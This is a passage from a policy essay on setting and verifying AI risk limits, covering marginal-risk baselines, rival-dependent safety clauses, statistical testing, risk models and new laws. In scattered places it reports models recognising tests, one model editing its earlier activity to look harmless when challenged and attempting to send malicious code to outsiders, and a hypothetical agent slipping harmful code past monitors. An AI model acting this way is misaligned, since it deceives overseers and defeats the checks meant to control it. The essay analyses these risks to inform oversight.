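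The defence also conflates estimating a risk with deciding how much risk is acceptable. Estimating the chance that a model will contribute to thousands of deaths is a very hard scientific problem, but deciding how large a chance would be too large is a choice about values, which a company can make before it has any data on its models. OpenAI and xAI have already put numbers on severity, so at least the severity half of the threshold is feasible.

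Companies already make rough estimates of likelihood too, but they express them in words. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, call undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" overall, but only "somewhat unlikely" on some of the individual lines of evidence. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20, and another 1 in 10,000. If the company published a range, even one as wide as 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, readers could compare it with a limit and see that the evidence did not yet show whether the risk was within that limit.

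Publishing p would increase the temptation for companies to produce estimates just below it, as Koessler and colleagues warned. They suggested that regulators check the companies' estimates and, if necessary, make their own. Regulators would need access to the companies' test results to do this, and intelligence of their own on likely attackers.

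## Absolute and marginal risk

In the biological misuse example, the regulator limited how much risk a model may add. It could instead have limited the total risk once the model is in use, and a model can meet the first limit but exceed the second.

Absolute risk is the total chance of a specified harm over a period with the model in use. Marginal risk is that chance minus a baseline, which is the chance of the same harm in a comparison situation. In the example, ten groups a year attempted an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, so the risk before the model's release was about 10 in 10,000 a year. A model exactly at its capability threshold adds 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 11 in 10,000. This meets a marginal limit of 1 in 10,000 but exceeds an absolute limit of 10 in 10,000. If only one group a year attempted an attack, a model that raised the risk from 1 to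 4 in 10,000 would exceed the marginal limit but stay within the absolute one.

The distinction between absolute and marginal risk hardly matters for a chemical plant, because without the plant there would be no explosion and the whole risk is marginal. It matters for AI misuse because some people will attempt attacks even without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without AI and then the increase from AI, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline, since a system has to exist before it can escape its operators.

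Each test has an obvious fault when used alone. If attackers had already pushed the risk to 12 in 10,000, an absolute limit of 10 in 10,000 would rule out even a harmless chess program. A marginal limit puts no cap on the total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), explains that developers have a practical reason to prefer the marginal test, because a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. For example, it is useful to know that a model doubles novices' success rate, regardless of whether ten groups or a thousand want to try an attack.

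### Choosing a baseline

The size of a marginal risk depends on the comparison, and developers use several.

| Baseline | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|
| No AI | Past attacks and accidents still show what people could do unaided |
| Existing tools, such as web search | Attackers can already use these tools, and society already lives with the result |
| The best AI models of a fixed date | Researchers can still reconstruct what people could do at that date |
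| The developer's previous model | The risk from that model was acceptable |
| Rivals' models | Attackers know of them and would switch to them, and the developer can judge their abilities and safeguards |
| Human performance | A task is no more dangerous when a model does it as well as a person |

The assumption about human performance is the weakest, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model but can't copy a chemist. The measurements are also unreliable. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that studies comparing models with people need to be more rigorous and more open about their methods.

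Suppose that 20% of novices complete a dangerous step with web search, 36% with the developer's previous model, 38% with a rival's model and 40% with the new one. The developer can truthfully report that the new model doubles the success rate, raises it by 11% or raises it by 5%, depending on the baseline.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) criticises developers for using marginal risk inconsistently. It found no shared baseline across companies, and it warns that shifting baselines can create a false sense of safety while absolute risk rises. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed the companies' policies and found that developers also do not consistently state which baseline they mean.

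Companies have good reasons to compare a model's risk with more than one baseline. For example, comparing a model with the previous one is a sensible way to spot a sudden jump in ability. But it is a problem when a company uses that comparison to decide whether the risk is acceptable, because the answer then depends on its decision about an earlier model, which it may have made using the same test.

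### Five small increases

If each of five releases adds 20% to the risk left by the one before, the final risk is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 times the original. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 4,000. The fifth release adds 41% of the original risk, twice as much as the first, although the developer of each would report a 20% increase. With four releases a year, the risk would multiply by 38 in five years.

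The same result follows if five companies each release a single model and compare it with the riskiest model already available. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which every decision looks justified in isolation. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep" from the same cause.

Ordinary tests could easily miss the increase in risk from one release to the next. If risk rises in proportion to novices' success at the hardest step, as in the earlier example, one release might raise that success rate from 20% to 24%. A study would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A study of a hundred people would usually find no significant difference for this release or for any of the next four. But after five releases the success rate would be about 50%, and a study comparing that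 with the original 20% would need only about 40 people in each group. Comparing each model with the last one therefore makes the increase harder to detect as well as easier to excuse.

The calculation leaves out anything that lowers the risk between releases, such as better vaccines or security patches. These would have to remove about a sixth of the risk after each release to cancel a 20% increase. That is possible in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models, but it is a poor assumption for biological weapons.

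Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk. They are most concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and say that a developer must not justify one such release by comparing it with the previous one. The developer can't withdraw the earlier model if the comparison turns out to be wrong. The European "at least as good" rule for railways prevents risk from accumulating because it allows no increase, and because a new railway often replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model usually adds to those already in use.

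### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some companies go further and let a rival's conduct affect their own safeguards. Williams and colleagues examined the frameworks of thirteen organisations in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The table gives their findings for five of these companies and uses a later policy for Anthropic.

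| Company and version | Role of rivals' models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if the harm would not occur without "this particular model" |
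| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It may justify going ahead partly by the risks that rivals' models already pose |

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promises that before making an adjustment it would "rigorously confirm" that the situation had changed and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause may not last in its present form. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company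 was rewriting the framework, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the framework to a new model and linked to the 2025 announcement.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a broader sentence saying that adopting its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues still lowered the company's score for risk tolerance because it can justify deployment by the increase in risk relative to competitors. Microsoft and Amazon use rivals' models as a baseline at most, and neither explicitly reserves the right to relax its requirements.

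Read literally, Meta's definition means that if two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model is critical, because the harm could still occur if either one were withheld. At least one of them would have been critical if released alone. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a clause like OpenAI's that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be "small". The 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which leaves less for such an exception to apply to. Under version 3.4, if industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding,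 it must publish what it knows about competitors and how this affected its decision. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Conversely, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show it has contained catastrophic risk, the policy commits Anthropic to match or exceed their overall standard, and to delay its own models if necessary.

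### Whether holding back would help

The simplest argument for these clauses assumes that every attacker can use an unguarded model. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and all ten groups in the earlier example switch to it, the first developer's filters no longer stop anyone. Removing the filters would not raise the risk, and keeping them costs money and annoys legitimate users.

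Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument for staying in business but a weaker one for dropping safeguards. A careful company makes the market safer mainly by attracting users away from less careful ones, which does little good if its own model has safeguards as weak as theirs.

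The argument about attackers also assumes that they would all switch to the riskier model. Williams and colleagues point out that some may not know about it or may find it too difficult to run. Suppose this is true of three of the ten groups. The first developer's safeguards stop nine in ten such groups, or an average of 2.7 a year. Without those safeguards, all three get help, and the yearly risk rises by 2.7 in 10,000, almost three times the limit in the original example. Attackers may also combine two models with different strengths, so a second unguarded model could increase the danger even from those who already use the first.

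The marginal risk argument mostly fails for accidents. If a model gives harmful medical advice, the number of people harmed depends on how many use it, and a second model with the same flaw may reach people whom the first did not. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping control. Together they pose roughly twice the risk of one.

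To rely on this argument, a developer has to know that it holds. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether its own model needed them. Judging a rival's model is even harder, because companies keep some safeguards secret and have a commercial reason to underrate each other's. The frameworks Williams and colleagues examined do not explain how a company would make this comparison.

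The deeper objection is that every developer can use the same reasoning. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI developers to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That is about 11% a year, and it stays 11% if the laboratory next door is equally careless. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* imagined three developers, each independently 80% likely to build a dangerous system. If such a system has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe once anybody builds it, the risks are:

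- with all three developers, 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 89.28%;
- with one fewer, 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 86.4%.

Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 2.88 percentage points. The three marginal risks add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total, so most of the risk is not attributed to any developer. Yet if all three stopped, the entire 89.28% risk would disappear.

Anthropic accepts much of this diagnosis, describes it as a collective action problem and wants regulation that covers every frontier developer. Its critics think writing the exception into company policy makes the problem worse. Their criticism has some merit, because a clause like OpenAI's lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest, and the promise to remain "more protective" than that developer may not require much.

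Regulators and courts in other fields are less willing to accept arguments based on marginal risk. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people. They also describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would not have prevented the disease, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

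### A fixed date, a shared budget or a ceiling

Fixing the baseline's date would keep earlier increases in risk in the comparison. Anthropic already does this for one threshold. It asks whether a model lets a well-resourced team develop a novel chemical or biological weapon without a world-leading specialist it would otherwise need, and a footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This precedent is useful but will be harder to apply each year. Researchers can rerun a 2023 model if someone has kept it, but they will struggle to find novices who have learned nothing from later models. A fixed date also makes it possible to measure the total increase in risk without first settling which developer should reduce it.

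A shared risk budget would assign that responsibility. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) observe that society accepts risk from all AI companies collectively, but their budget applies to one system at a time. A company could choose any mix of safeguards that reduced the system's risk to a socially acceptable level. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a budget among the components of a single system. Dividing one among competing companies would go further than either proposal.

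Suppose a regulator allows AI to add 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk of a biological attack and divides this equally among five developers, so each gets 1 in 50,000. The regulator should calculate each developer's risk as if its model were the only one available, because marginal risks measured against rivals' models can add up to far less than the total, as they did with the three developers. Five risks calculated this way can't add up to less than the true total unless the models are more dangerous in combination. They may add up to more, since several models might help the same attackers, but that errs on the side of safety.

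In the earlier example, this smaller share would reduce the permitted success rate at the hardest step from 40% to 24%, a difference that takes about 1,700 people per group to detect. Equal shares would also give a developer with a thousand users the same allowance as one with a billion, while shares based on current use would favour established companies. A newcomer's share would have to come from another developer. A developer outside the regulator's reach could use up the whole budget by itself.

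A simpler arrangement combines a marginal test with an absolute ceiling. Suppose the original risk is 1 in 10,000, each release may raise the current risk by up to 20%, and the ceiling is 2 in 10,000. Three releases that each add the full 20% bring the risk to 1.73 in 10,000. A fourth would bring it to 2.07, so the regulator would refuse it. The ceiling limits the total risk without requiring anyone to divide a budget, but it rewards whoever releases first. The regulator could reduce that incentive by requiring all developers to strengthen their safeguards as the total approaches the ceiling. It could do this for models that run on a company's own computers, but not for copies people have already downloaded.

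The regulator also needs a rule for when total risk is already above the ceiling, or it would have to ban even the chess program. It could allow releases that add no measurable risk and require developers to reduce the risk from models that do. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* similarly recommends that developers prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own marginal contribution is small, but the policy sets no ceiling.

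Under a ceiling, a careless release by one company reduces the risk that others may add, whereas under OpenAI's clause it can give them more freedom. Careful developers would therefore have little reason to accept a ceiling unless the regulator could also make the careless company restore its safeguards or withdraw its model.

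## Whether evidence can show that a limit is met

A risk limit is only useful if someone can tell whether a model meets it. The most direct way to find out is to test the model many times and count the failures. This works for common failures, but measuring rare ones takes an enormous number of tests.

### Counting clean tests

Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n passes can rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 passes in a row, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

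| Limit on failures per test | Clean tests needed | Time at one minute per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A developer can run many copies of a model at once, and 10,000 copies would finish the tests in the last row in about seven months. If the model fails once, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 tests to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

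Regulators usually state limits per year, so a limit must also be converted into a chance of failure per test. Suppose a model answers a billion requests a year, and the regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that any answer leads to a disaster. The chance per answer can then be at most 1 in 10 trillion, which would take 30 trillion tests without a failure to show. The developer can reduce the number of tests by testing only dangerous requests. If one request in a million could lead to a disaster, the model receives 1,000 such requests a year and may fail on at most 1 in 10 million of them. Showing this takes 30 million tests without a failure, but the developer must now know which requests are dangerous and how often people make them.

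### Why AI tests count for less

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use. A chatbot's clean record is weak evidence of how the same model will behave after the company connects it to customers' email and bank accounts. Users also try wordings that the testers didn't. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the format of harmful requests, with no change in meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5–20%.

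Another assumption is that each test adds new information. Suppose a developer writes 300 scenarios and runs 100 slight variations of each, and the variations of a scenario always pass or fail together. The 30,000 tests then provide only as much information as 300, so the upper bound is 1 in 100. Failures in real use can also happen at the same time. A thousand copies of a model share the same flaw and may all meet the conditions that trigger it on the same day, whereas the brakes on a thousand lorries wear out at different times.

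The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test. If it misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, it could pass all 30,000. In the scenarios that the UK AI Security Institute ran after the July 2026 incident, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 89% of runs described the results it received as fabricated. If only the other 11% show how the model would behave in real use, 30,000 clean runs count as 3,300, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,100. Even 3,300 is a generous count, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

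In its March review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that a model's ability to recognise tests could weaken the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists this as a limitation and concedes that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The developer needs tests that the model can't tell from ordinary work, and a way to confirm this, because more tests of the same kind don't help.

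### Certifying a black box

Levy and Perl propose requiring developers to obtain a certificate, based on statistical testing, before deployment. A regulator would publish the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. A tester would then sample the system's answers and calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system would pass if that bound were no higher than the regulator's limit. The tester would need the system's answers and its confidence in each possible answer, but wouldn't need to see how it works inside.

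Their example is a car's automatic emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The procedure goes as follows:

1. The tester takes a picture that the system labels correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, with glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise.
2. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in the most plausible wrong answer.
3. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester uses the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would win.
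4. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The bell curve lets the tester estimate the rate of a failure that never occurred in the sample, but the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where the tester has little or no data. Researchers checked the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance network of 300 neurons, which was small enough to analyse exactly, and the method's estimates were within 1% of the true values.

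The method is less dependable for language models. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the scores often did not fit a bell curve, which removes the formal guarantee. The estimates were still close. In one case the method estimated the model's reliability at 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for comparing two products, but it is 17 times as large as a limit of 1 in 10,000.

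It is also hard to make the margin for sampling error small enough. For the braking system, Levy and Perl use aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour and calculate the margin with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. In its standard form, the formula would require about 2.3 billion billion pictures to reduce the margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence, which would take 73 years at a billion pictures a second. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and leave certifying a real system to future work.

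The proposal's main strength is that a regulator must publicly state an acceptable failure rate before anyone can issue a certificate. Levy and Perl say that the developer must not choose this figure, but they don't specify how the regulator should. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the stated range. A regulator can list the kinds of glare and dirt that can affect a car's camera, but not everything that a person could write to a general-purpose model. The people most likely to cause a disaster with such a model will also be attacking it deliberately.

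### Modelling the route to harm

When a disaster is too rare for engineers to estimate its probability from past cases, they break it into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines risk modelling as this combination of scenarios and estimates. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches into what might happen next, while a fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the failures that could cause it.

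In an invented example, an AI agent that writes software for a bank tries to insert harmful code 100 times a year. A monitoring program misses 1 attempt in 100, and a human reviewer misses 1 in 50 of those that get past the monitor. Multiplying along the event tree gives 100 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.02 successful attempts a year, or about one every 50 years.

A fault tree might show that the monitor can also fail because someone has switched it off. If it is off 1% of the time, its total failure rate is nearly 2%, and harmful code gets through once in 25 years. This calculation still assumes that the reviewer reads the code as carefully as they would without a monitor. If the reviewer trusts the monitor and misses half of what it lets through, harmful code reaches the bank's systems about once a year.

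Dependence between safeguards is a familiar problem in nuclear safety, where one flood can disable two pumps. It may be worse with AI because a capable model can defeat several safeguards with the same deceptive method. When people challenged its code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which could mislead both a monitor and a reviewer.

Modellers ask experts to estimate probabilities that nobody has measured. Careful modellers first test the experts on questions with known answers, to decide whose estimates deserve more weight, and ask for ranges instead of single figures. A computer then draws a value from each range many thousands of times, which shows how uncertain the final result is. If a scenario has four steps and the experts could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way on each, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 9 either way, provided their errors are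 independent. If the experts are too optimistic by a factor of 3 on every step for the same reason, the result is wrong by a factor of 81.

Badly designed questions can make even this range meaningless. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that its model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

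Touzet and colleagues found that most published attempts to estimate AI risk measure only what a model can do. They also found that developers often choose what to quantify based on what they can measure, when they should base it on which scenarios matter most.

Touzet and colleagues compared risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five industries combined estimates of probability with requirements that apply however unlikely the event is. A reactor's designer, for instance, may have to show that its emergency cooling can cope with a complete break in the largest pipe. Touzet and colleagues think AI needs both estimates and requirements. They suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand.

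That division of work could carry over to AI fairly easily, but without the guarantees. Engineers can calculate how a pipe will behave because they designed it and understand the steel. AI developers fit billions of numbers to data and have no design that explains why the resulting model behaves as it does. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI whose safety can be proved. Until that research succeeds, a regulator can demand firm guarantees only about a model's surroundings, such as a test computer with no internet connection. Those guarantees can fail too, as Anthropic and its testing partner learned when a configuration mistake connected their supposedly isolated tests to the internet.

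### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A risk model can produce a very small number, but the model itself may be mistaken. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg divided the chance of a disaster into two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the real risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1 in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the calculated figure. Refining the analysis until it gives 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total. The total falls much only if the analysts make a mistake less likely or find some other reason to think that the danger is small.

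Expert calculations sometimes contain serious mistakes. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with more than twice the force physicists had predicted. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction, but it did. The fallout contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Anthropic has made a mistake of this type on a smaller scale. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. It then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The earlier analysis had relied on this flawed safeguard, however good the rest of it was.

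How much a possible flaw in an analysis matters depends on how dangerous the activity would seem without that analysis, so this argument doesn't make everything look dangerous. If the analysis of a new type of bread is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is still negligible, because bread has no known way of causing one. Some people's estimates of the danger from AI are alarming. Ord's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 in 1,000 a year. By existential catastrophe he means extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

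Someone who put the chance of extinction alone at 1 in 1,000 if a safety argument is flawed would need an argument with no more than a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed to meet HSE's individual limit of 1 in 10,000. Extending HSE's line for large accidents to the whole world gives a limit of about one in a trillion, and to meet that, the chance of a flaw would have to be about 1 in a billion. Nobody can make a single argument that reliable. Two independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, have a 1 in a million chance of both being flawed. The physicists who studied colliders had something like this, since they could appeal both to theory and to the Moon's long survival under cosmic rays. A developer whose arguments all rely on the same tests of the same model has much less protection.

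### What METR agreed with, and why

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic offers four lines of evidence that its models don't have severe, undetected misalignment across all their work: experience with earlier models, experiments in which people deliberately trained models to misbehave, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. From all four, it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely". This is a stronger conclusion than it draws from any single line, which is reasonable if the lines would fail for different reasons. But if recent models have become better at recognising tests, both the test results and the comparison with earlier models become less reliable.

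In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models in July had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

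A finding that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause serious harm is a poor basis for approving the next model, which will probably be more capable. Such a finding can be true and useful for the current model, but it shows little about how well safeguards would work on a stronger one.

METR also was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the review would produce a verdict of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low, and 60% of the time when it is high, that verdict reduces the chance of high risk only to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but in general a reassuring verdict is strong evidence only if the reviewers would probably have reached a different one had the danger been real.

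Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR said its conclusions did not change during the company's checks. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders with only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

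METR had similarly agreed in May that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but it wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone. Its own tests helped persuade it, as did the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

For the August report's claims about automated research, Anthropic gave METR much more access, including to extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The commentary on the August report noted that Anthropic's best task-based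 tests had "saturated", meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. If a model is considered safe mainly because its abilities are limited, saturation removes some of the evidence for its safety when that evidence matters most.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, adds that the risk is hard to bound confidently even for the next few months, because AI that helps build its successors might suddenly produce far more powerful systems. This makes it hard to show that a yearly limit is met, since the evidence must stay valid for a year. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their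 evidence as possible, so that scientists outside the companies can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators too.

### A margin for what nobody has calculated

Regulators often have to act before they know how likely a danger is. One common response is to add a safety margin, as when an engineer designs a lift cable to hold several times its heaviest load. HSE used such a margin in its 1992 document on nuclear power. Risk calculations for a reactor could not include every human error, and HSE judged that the omitted errors would raise the risk by less than a factor of ten. If the calculated risk was 1 in a million a year, the true risk would therefore be below 1 in 100,000, HSE's benchmark for new stations.

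It is reasonable to accept such a bound for a reactor because the industry had decades of operating experience by 1992. Automatic systems can also shut a reactor down when its operators make a mistake, and the operators' abilities change little from year to year.

The evidence on AI does not support a tenfold safety margin. In the UK institute's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% or fewer, a difference of at least a factor of 60 between models from the same company. The rate fell in this case, but an assessor who had tested only the newer models and applied a tenfold margin would have badly underestimated the risk from Mythos 5. A margin also has to cover an unknown amount of risk that the tests missed because the models recognised them as tests.

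It is easier to limit what a system can do when it fails than to estimate how likely it is to fail. If a company runs 1,000 AI purchasing agents and its bank lets each spend at most £100 a day, together they can't spend more than £100,000 a day, even if every one of them fails. The company doesn't need to know how likely a failure is, as long as the bank, not the agents, enforces the cap. Similar caps on the number of copies, their permissions or the machines they can reach would limit some accidents. Such caps don't limit the harm from a model that explains how to make a weapon, because that harm happens outside any system the developer controls.

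### Asking insurers about imaginary disasters

In 2001, HSE advised giving more weight to consequences as likelihood becomes more uncertain, so someone has to estimate how bad the consequences would be. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government ask insurers to make that estimate for AI. Carpenter is a political scientist at Harvard who studies regulation.

Their model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001 to share the largest losses between the government and insurers. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario and asks insurers to estimate their own losses and the government's share. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia, while others attack a large cloud-computing company with malicious software. The Treasury supplies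 the coordinates of the crash and the time needed to restore the service. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, total estimated losses exceeded $240 billion.

All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and the response rate has been at least 90%. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues expect an AI version to produce damage estimates, suggest precautions while people write the scenarios, and train insurers to think about unprecedented events.

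The theory behind the proposal comes from an earlier paper. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to estimating AI catastrophes is that analysts can't list the events they would assign probabilities to. People also tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. Inventing scenarios systematically is meant to fill out the list.

An AI version of the exercise would supply only part of a risk threshold, because it would help a regulator estimate severity but leave the probability as uncertain as before. Insurers in the terrorism programme estimate the losses if the scenario happens, and nobody asks them how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues also claim that insurers' discipline would lead them to play down the least plausible disasters. It is hard to see how, when insurers are told to assume that the scenario has happened. They could still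 identify a scenario whose damage makes no sense, such as a power cut that costs more than the region's entire economy.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters might be far larger than terrorist attacks, perhaps global, and that one could set off others. They reply that a biological weapon or a huge cyberattack would do similar damage whether or not AI had helped cause it, so insurers' existing knowledge would still apply. This is a good answer for misuse but a less convincing one for a loss of control over AI, which resembles nothing insurers have paid for. Insurers also can't say much about a disaster that would leave no customers to compensate.

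### Precaution and gradual release

When the evidence is too weak to assess how likely a harm is, regulators can still take precautions. HSE's policy in 2001 was to do so if there was good reason to think that serious harm might occur, even if the chance was remote. A plausible account of how the harm would come about could be a good enough reason. Unlike Cheney's one percent doctrine, this policy doesn't require anyone to treat a remote chance as a certainty, and the regulator can relax its controls as the evidence improves.

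The July 2026 incident gives good reason to worry about models that deceive people to complete a task. It is still very uncertain how often this would happen in ordinary use and how much harm it could do.

A cautious developer could release a model in stages, starting with 1,000 vetted users and few outside connections, and expanding only after a clean record. If each user gives the model 30 tasks, the developer has 30,000 trials under real conditions, which avoids some of the problems with artificial tests. If the monitoring would have noticed a failure and found none, then by the rule of three the failure rate for those tasks is probably below 1 in 10,000.

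A rate just below that limit could still produce almost 30 failures in the next 300,000 tasks. That may be tolerable if a failure means a wrong invoice or a deleted file that someone can restore. Gradual release is much less useful against biological attacks, because attackers could take years to act on a model's advice, and the developer would record no failures in the meantime.

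## What AI laws and draft laws set as the limit

A developer that releases a model in stages has to decide beforehand what result would make it stop the release. By December 2026, three sets of rules covered how large developers should make and record such decisions: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic had also shown members of Congress a draft bill that would let the US government stop a model. All four describe a harm without setting a maximum probability for it.

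| Instrument | Harm | Likelihood | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | "Systemic" risks to health, safety, rights or society | No figure; the risk must be "acceptable" | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision | The developer may not go ahead until it finds the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer | The developer must apply its own published safeguards or face a fine |
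| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The developer, though a state office can make rules | As in California, with higher fines for repeat violations |
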